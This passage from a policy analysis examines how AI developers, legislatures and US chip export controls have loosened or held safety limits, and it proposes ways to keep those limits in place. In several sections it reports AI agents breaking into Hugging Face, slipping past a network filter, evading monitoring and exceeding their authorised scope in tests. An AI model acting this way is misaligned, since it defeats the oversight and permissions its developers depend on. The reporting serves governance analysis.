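| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and MI325X | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The computer export limit of the 1990s rose seven times in a row, whereas the chip controls tightened before 2025, loosened from 2025 and then tightened again, so they did not move in only one direction.

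The changes from July 2025 to January 2026 look much more like ratcheting. The government first allowed the H20 and then, after Beijing had rejected it, the far more powerful H200. Kessler defended the change by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but the H200 had not become less useful for training AI. The January rule contains no estimate of what the chips would add to China's military or AI capacity. BIS did not have to seek public comment first, and no law required the president to justify the change to Congress and wait before making it, as the 1997 law on computer exports had done.

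The government can still stop further H200 sales. When it raised the computer limit, exporters no longer needed a licence for machines below the new figure, but every H200 sale still needs one. BIS could therefore refuse the next application without changing any rule, though it can't recover chips that Nvidia has already delivered.

The reversal of November 2026 was only partial. The new rule restricted the rental of chips abroad and required licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Direct sales of the H200 to China remained eligible for case-by-case review. Nvidia stopped these sales voluntarily and could reverse that decision.

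The tightening does not show that the US system reliably corrects itself. It did not come from the department that had loosened the controls. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule came within days of Huang's resignation, when the Megaspeed affair had put smuggling in the news. For most of 2026, China's import policy did more than US licensing to keep H200s out of the country.

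The January ceiling may rise again. When Trump approved the H200, it was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Rubin chips have since started shipping, so Blackwell is now one generation behind too. If that gap is enough to make a chip safe to sell, the same argument already applies to Blackwell.

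## How AI companies and legislatures revised their own limits

AI developers can change the limits they set on their own models without anyone's permission, whereas Nvidia needed the government's permission to sell the H200 in China. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their limits. Legislatures have also weakened AI laws, mostly before the duties took effect. Most of these revisions kept the same threshold but weakened the requirements for developers that cross it.

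### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to stricter sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop training more powerful models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

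The version history published by Anthropic (2026) lists seven revisions up to May 2026. These four bear most directly on the limits.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Models at the time | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every 3 months | Every 6 months | None yet needed ASL-3 safeguards | To avoid rushed tests |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Claude Opus 4 was eight days from release | A "minor revision" |
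| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | No such pledge; public goals and risk reports | Opus 4.6 was hard to place below the AI research threshold | Unclear thresholds, politics, and safeguards beyond one company |
| April 2026 | AI research threshold open to two readings | The reading that is probably harder to reach | As above | Clarification |

The first change came after Anthropic breached its policy by finishing a round of tests three days late. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, as the company argued, but they also let a model improve for longer before anyone checks it.

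After Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it could meet the standard without showing that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. The earlier standard may have been impossible for any company to meet, but a company that discovers this just before a launch has an obvious reason to change the standard rather than delay the launch.

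Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went much further. It dropped the pledge to pause, and Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Two weeks before its release, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder.

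In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic added that the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and that no single company could build some of the later safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

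The difficulty with pausing is that rivals would carry on, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Unclear thresholds are a good reason to write better ones, but they don't explain why Anthropic gave up the pause. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a line can assume that it has, and Anthropic says it did so. A lack of adequate safeguards doesn't make a pause impossible either. Stopping requires no new technology, and the original policy prescribed it for cases where safeguards were inadequate.

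Pausing alone could also reduce safety if less careful developers then took the lead. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noted that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepted that the company was partly to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what rivals did. They can both be right, because the text permitted the change but outsiders who relied on the pledge had good reason to think it was firmer.

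Some revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to approve the reviewers. These changes make it easier to see what risks Anthropic is taking, though they don't oblige it to stop taking them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

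OpenAI called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document." It allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scale with two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because persuasion did not fit that definition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this change made mandatory disinformation tests voluntary.

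A new clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful serious competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and that competitor's blocked 50%, this condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%. The condition about overall risk is stricter as written, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and it becomes easier to meet once the competitor's model is available to anyone who wants to do harm.

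OpenAI said that its most advanced models at the time could not cause severe harm, even without safeguards. Two months later, it was preparing for models that might reach High capability in biology.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. At that level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities.

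GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities before the company had updated its safety framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing any work on the model that didn't meet stronger security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

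Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal rating, OpenAI never had to halt, because it announced the rating and the solution together. But the company had already suspected for 25 days that the rating would apply, and some Astra training continued during that time under the stricter controls. OpenAI slowed down considerably but did not make the complete stop that the framework seemed to require.

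The evidence for the safeguards was substantial. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI did not say what results would have been too poor for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring, which was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on.

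In November, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The definition of Critical had not changed since 2025, but OpenAI now restricted access to a model with that rating, which had once meant "halt".

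### Laws softened before they applied

| Law | Earlier text | Later text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products | December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical standards weren't ready |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; ability to shut models down; yearly audits | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Governor objected to regulating by cost and compute |
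| New York, RAISE Act | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Framework and incident reports; fines up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Consistency with California |

The EU's postponement of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer that releases a system during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to meet those duties.

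SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations despite the governor's objection, but dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. California had no such rules before SB 53, because SB 1047 never took effect. GPT-4.5 had probably exceeded 10^26 operations by the time the governor signed SB 53, so SB 1047 would already have applied to a real product. New York's legislature had passed a stricter version of its bill, but the state replaced it before any developer had to comply. Illinois, by contrast, passed a law that requires audits.

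SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that loosens its framework may also loosen its legal duties. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model contrary to its own safety commitments, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. If courts enforced only the compliance document, OpenAI could weaken any stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework without changing its legal duties.

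### Pauses the frameworks did not require

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools.

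OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such delays as time needed to meet the company's safety standards. The 2025 framework has no threshold for staying within scope, so OpenAI was stricter in this case than its written capability limits required.

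Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

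### Competition or better judgement

Companies and legislatures may have loosened their limits because rivals were gaining on them, or because experience showed that the early limits were badly designed. The timing of the changes fits both explanations. A company under pressure will change a rule when the rule starts to get in the way, which is also when the company first has to apply it and discovers its faults.

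The direction of the changes is more informative. Early thresholds should have been too lenient about as often as too strict, so honest corrections would go both ways. Instead, companies mostly weakened the written rules that could stop a launch, while expanding their duties to publish information. That pattern suggests competition drove the changes, but the pauses of 2026 suggest honest correction. OpenAI had not rated the model that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, so it learned that a model below its strictest threshold could cause serious harm, and it responded at its own expense. By then, it was also under intense public scrutiny.

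It also matters whether the company still believes in the old safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from the stricter measures it thinks would manage the risks if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic had not concluded that those measures were unnecessary, so competition better explains the change to the pause pledge. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to one model.

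Investors may exert less pressure than executives fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, which it announced only eleven days after going public. One day's trading is weak evidence, and customers might react differently if a rival had a better model for six weeks.

Internal drafts would be the most useful evidence of why companies revised their limits, because they would show whether safety or commercial staff first asked for a change and what evidence they had. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but the developers write it themselves.

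A binding rule for every developer would be a clearer test, because no company would have to pause alone. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has called for shared capability thresholds so that careful companies don't lose out, and that it says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. Amodei has proposed legislation that would let regulators block training. One would expect both positions from companies that loosened their limits because of rivals. But supporting a law commits a company to little until the law is likely to pass, and a company that then lobbied to weaken the duty to stop could not easily use competition as an excuse.

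## Rules that keep a line where it was set

A law that binds every developer stops any one company from dropping its promises, but whoever can amend the law can still loosen it. Even without an amendment, a fixed limit allows more capable systems as training methods improve. Lowering the limit on a schedule offsets this capability creep. Legislators can slow repeated increases by making the limit easier to lower than to raise, or by keeping a veto over changes. They can also assign enforcement to an agency that has no duty to promote the industry and so has less reason to ask for a higher limit.

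### A limit that falls every year

A compute limit keeps permitting the same capability only if it falls as fast as methods improve. If the limit starts at L and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years should be L ÷ g^t. The table applies this to a limit of 10^25 operations, using four of the rates researchers have estimated. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to complete a run of the permitted size in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. That number starts at about 2,900.

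| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year | Limit after three years | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | About 710 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | About 108 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | About 14 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^22 | About 3 |

When a limit is fixed, an agency that is short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit lets the line weaken by doing nothing. A schedule of falling limits prevents this because each reduction takes effect unless someone acts to stop it.

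But the legislator has to guess how fast efficiency will grow. If the schedule assumes that it triples every year and it grows sixfold instead, after three years the law permits models that would originally have taken 8 × 10^25 operations. If the schedule assumes sixfold growth and efficiency only triples, the law forbids models that would originally have needed as little as an eighth of the original limit. A cautious legislator could set a modest rate and let the agency speed it up when tests show that models under the limit are getting stronger.

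A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce, because a developer needs fewer chips to break it. If efficiency grew sixfold a year and the limit fell to match, a limit that started at 10^25 operations could be broken after three years with 14 H100s instead of 2,900. Inspectors can find a data centre with 2,900 H100s, but 14 fit in two ordinary servers. A cluster of 14 would also be too small for the controls in a draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, which cover clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the limit would fall to 1.7 × 10^20 operations after ten years, which a single H100 can perform in five days. A schedule can therefore hold a line for some years but not permanently.

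MIRI's draft partly deals with this by starting lower and slowing the research itself. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict work on more efficient methods. DeepSeek pre-trained the model behind R1 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would ban repeating a training run from 2024. If efficiency triples annually, starting ten times below the EU's threshold would offset about two years of efficiency gains. The research restrictions could gain much more time, but governments would find them the hardest part to verify.

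### Easier to tighten than to relax

Under US law, the Department of Energy may raise the minimum efficiency of a household appliance such as an air conditioner, but may not lower it. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration issued a stricter standard for central air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this. The rule stopped a new administration from loosening the standard, as a permanent AI limit would have to, although Congress could still have changed the law.

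Requiring a second body to agree to any loosening makes a line much more likely to last. With a 5% chance of loosening each year, a line has only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If a second body must also agree, and does so half the time, the yearly chance of loosening falls to 2.5% and the line's chance of lasting fifty years rises to 28%. If the second body agrees only one time in ten, the line's chance of lasting rises to 78%. These figures assume that the second body judges independently, which a legislature controlled by the president's party may not do.

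The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a limit that became stricter. It first gave developed countries until the late 1990s to halve their use of CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

Governments could act this fast because of the treaty's adjustment procedure. They normally have to ratify a treaty change before it binds them, and the Protocol follows that rule when they add a new chemical. But a change to the timetable for a chemical already on the list binds every member about six months after formal notice, even those that opposed it. Members try to reach consensus first. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other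 countries voting.

The procedure makes limits easy to tighten, but it has no special barrier to relaxing them. In 2018 governments used it to widen a small allowance for HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, so that owners could keep servicing old fire-protection equipment. Governments almost always tightened the timetable for other reasons. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so some of them gained from each cut. A panel of scientists reported on the ozone layer at least every four years. And a tonne of CFCs does the same damage today as it did in 1987, so the treaty never faced anything like capability creep.

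Cheating on the Montreal Protocol could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again. A secret AI training run leaves no such atmospheric trace. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a fast procedure helps governments that already want to tighten a limit, but weak evidence that it would protect an AI limit from governments that want to loosen it.

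### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. A faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears around day 14, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in statutes or guidelines.

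The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory stood for more than thirty years, but for most of that time nobody could cross it, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive there for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion and suggested that review committees could consider individual experiments where the public and the law supported them.

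The change did not affect British law, under which growing an embryo for 15 days remained a crime. In the United States, which has no federal statute setting the limit, the guidelines had been one of the main restraints. The limit therefore held better where only Parliament could change it than where it depended on a professional society whose members wanted to do the research.

The relaxation may have been justified. Many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks, and scientists know little about that period because they can't study it directly. But the reason for stopping at 14 days stayed the same between 2016 and 2021, while researchers became able to do experiments that the limit prevented.

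Researchers can also grow structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, that resemble an embryo of about 14 days. A limit on embryos may not cover them, depending on how the country defines an embryo. A ban on superintelligence could have both problems, since no company can break it yet, and developers may eventually build something that does the same work as a superintelligence without meeting the legal definition.

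### A veto for the legislature

The EU's AI Act gives legislators a veto over changes to its 10^25 threshold. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission can amend the threshold, but the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The veto obstructs increases and reductions equally, which favours loosening because an unchanged threshold permits more each year.

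US law allows less, because the Supreme Court held in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can't cancel an agency's decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress can instead pass a new law, which the president may veto, or decline to give the agency power to change a number in the first place. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 does the latter. Under the bill text published by U.S. Congress, the responsible secretary may only "propose" a new definition to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Congress Docket explains that the replacement needs congressional approval. This would prevent the secretary from raising the threshold alone, but also from lowering it.

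Three Republican and three Democratic senators proposed another approach for chips in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to refuse every licence to send China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more. This would write into law the ceiling that BIS set as policy in January. For chips that came on the market after 1 January 2026, the main limit would be 4,800, as in the 2023 rule. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but not a new chip designed with a TPP of 20,999. The bill would also require a licence for any data-centre chip that reads its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which would have included the H20, at 4,000.

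Changing these numbers would be difficult. The Commerce Department would first have to send Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and BIS would then have to wait 24 months. After that, BIS could change a number only if the change did not harm national security, the department had consulted two congressional committees at least 30 days earlier, and a majority of an interagency committee approved. The 24-month wait applies to both loosening and tightening, but the security condition makes loosening harder, because a stricter limit will usually meet it.

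The bill's best feature is that it makes refusal the default. BIS would have to refuse all licences for the chips the bill covers until 14 days after Congress received the strategy, and the bill sets no deadline for the strategy. A department that wanted to sell chips to China would therefore have to do the analysis first. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials raised the computer limit without completing the security studies that the law required.

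Once licensing resumed, BIS would have to send the two committees each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it arrived during the summer. It would also have to certify, with reasons, that the sale would not help China's military or reduce America's lead in installed computing power. The committees could only publicise the licence or try to pass a law blocking it in time. The 180-day wait on computer exports showed that a delay alone does not stop a determined administration.

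| Text | Does the limit fall by itself? | Who can raise it? | Is lowering it easier than raising it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | No | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | Congress, on a secretary's proposal | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No | BIS, after 24 months and with an interagency majority | Partly, because of the security condition |
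| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, compute threshold | No, but the secretary adjusts it every year | The secretary, if the adjustment may go up | Depends on what limits the adjustment |

### An agency with one job

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics argued that it neglected safety in favor of promotion, and in 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The separation has not been complete, since in 2024 Congress ordered the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

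The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, follows the 1974 model. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The duties listed in the press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, do not include promoting the industry. BIS, by contrast, belongs to a department that also promotes exports.

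Giving an agency a single duty doesn't make it independent. The president can fire a cabinet secretary at will. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A secretary he appointed would probably read the department's powers narrowly.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

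The bill's sponsors changed the published wording of their ban on superintelligence within three weeks.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, when Sanders introduced the Senate bill, instead describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", without explaining the change. It also doesn't mention easy modification. The later wording is broader in one respect, because it covers AI that could destroy humanity as well as AI that could disempower it.

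The looser phrasing appeared from the start. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which covers the 3 September announcement, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence" as well as those that match it.

Dropping "match" from the definition could decide whether products already on sale are legal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the first definition might have banned Astra at once, whereas under the second a prosecutor would have to show that it outperformed people in most domains.

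Without the clause on easy modification, a developer could keep a model just under the line and save the last improvement for later. Other parts of the bill may prevent this. The Standard reports that it would also restrict systems that could help create a superintelligence, and Roll Call reports that it would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to modify one's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. These abilities are easier to test for than superiority to humans. But current models can already deceive people in some tests, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

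During the bill's pause on advanced AI, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, or release one that wasn't already public. The ban on fine-tuning closes a gap that the US order of 2023 left open. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, so a president who opposed the law could end it early by hiring quickly and adopting weak rules. In an earlier bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), Sanders proposed halting data centre construction until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from AI. That condition is harder to meet because both chambers would have to agree on a law.

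The secretary would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, but The Standard's account of the House bill doesn't specify whether the threshold could go up or down. A secretary free to raise it could set it at 10^26 in the first year, and fewer companies would then need the department's approval. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but its enforcers would no longer track the models closest to superintelligence. A short clause could prevent this by letting the secretary lower the threshold by regulation and leaving any increase to Congress.

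The penalties address threshold gaming by covering anyone who circumvents the pause or the ban, as well as anyone who openly violates them. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Courts may hesitate to impose such severe penalties for circumvention unless the bill defines it precisely. The penalties don't address creep or ratcheting, because neither involves circumvention.

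### The case for limits that can rise

A limit that is hard to change also preserves the mistakes of the people who set it, and even a sensible limit can become outdated, as the 1992 limit on computer exports did. Legislators know less about AI than they did about computers, so the first limit they set is more likely to be wrong. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" instead of endorsing their ban.

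Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an alternative on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams, he wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, independent testers to examine it, and the government to be able to block it if it is unsafe. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Under such a law, the permitted level of capability would rise as safety improved. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to release more capable models as its safeguards improve. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely.

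Amodei's waiting period limits a company to six successive generations a year if the wait is 60 days and four if it is 90, but the wait alone doesn't restrict how much stronger each generation may be. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the periods "too fast". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one by one could give risky development official backing.

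The reliability of tests is central to the dispute. Suppose raising a limit has a 95% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years. If not, it does 100 units of irreversible harm. A year of testing would catch four out of five dangerous cases and raise no false alarms.

| Decision | Expected value if the harm is 100 | Expected value if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
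| Raise the limit now | 4.5 | −40.5 |
| Test for a year, then raise it unless the tests find danger | 7.55 | −1.45 |
| Never raise it | 0 | 0 |

With a harm of 100, a rule requiring a year of evidence would do best, and a rule forbidding all increases would lose most of the benefit. With a harm of 1,000, never raising the limit is best unless the tests improve. Someone who believes a superintelligence could kill everyone will estimate a much greater harm and would need almost perfect tests before agreeing to an increase. Amodei and the bill's sponsors could therefore accept the same procedure for chips or ordinary models and still disagree about superintelligence.

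Companies also may not support in Congress what they propose in essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of Amodei's essay. But he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in narrow circumstances.

Some supporters of a ban don't insist that it be permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the sponsors that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. MIRI's draft agreement targets the "premature" creation of superintelligence. Even an entrenched ban can end if enough people come to think it is wrong. The United States wrote its prohibition of alcohol into the Constitution, where repeal takes two thirds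 of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, but repealed it less than fourteen years after it took effect.
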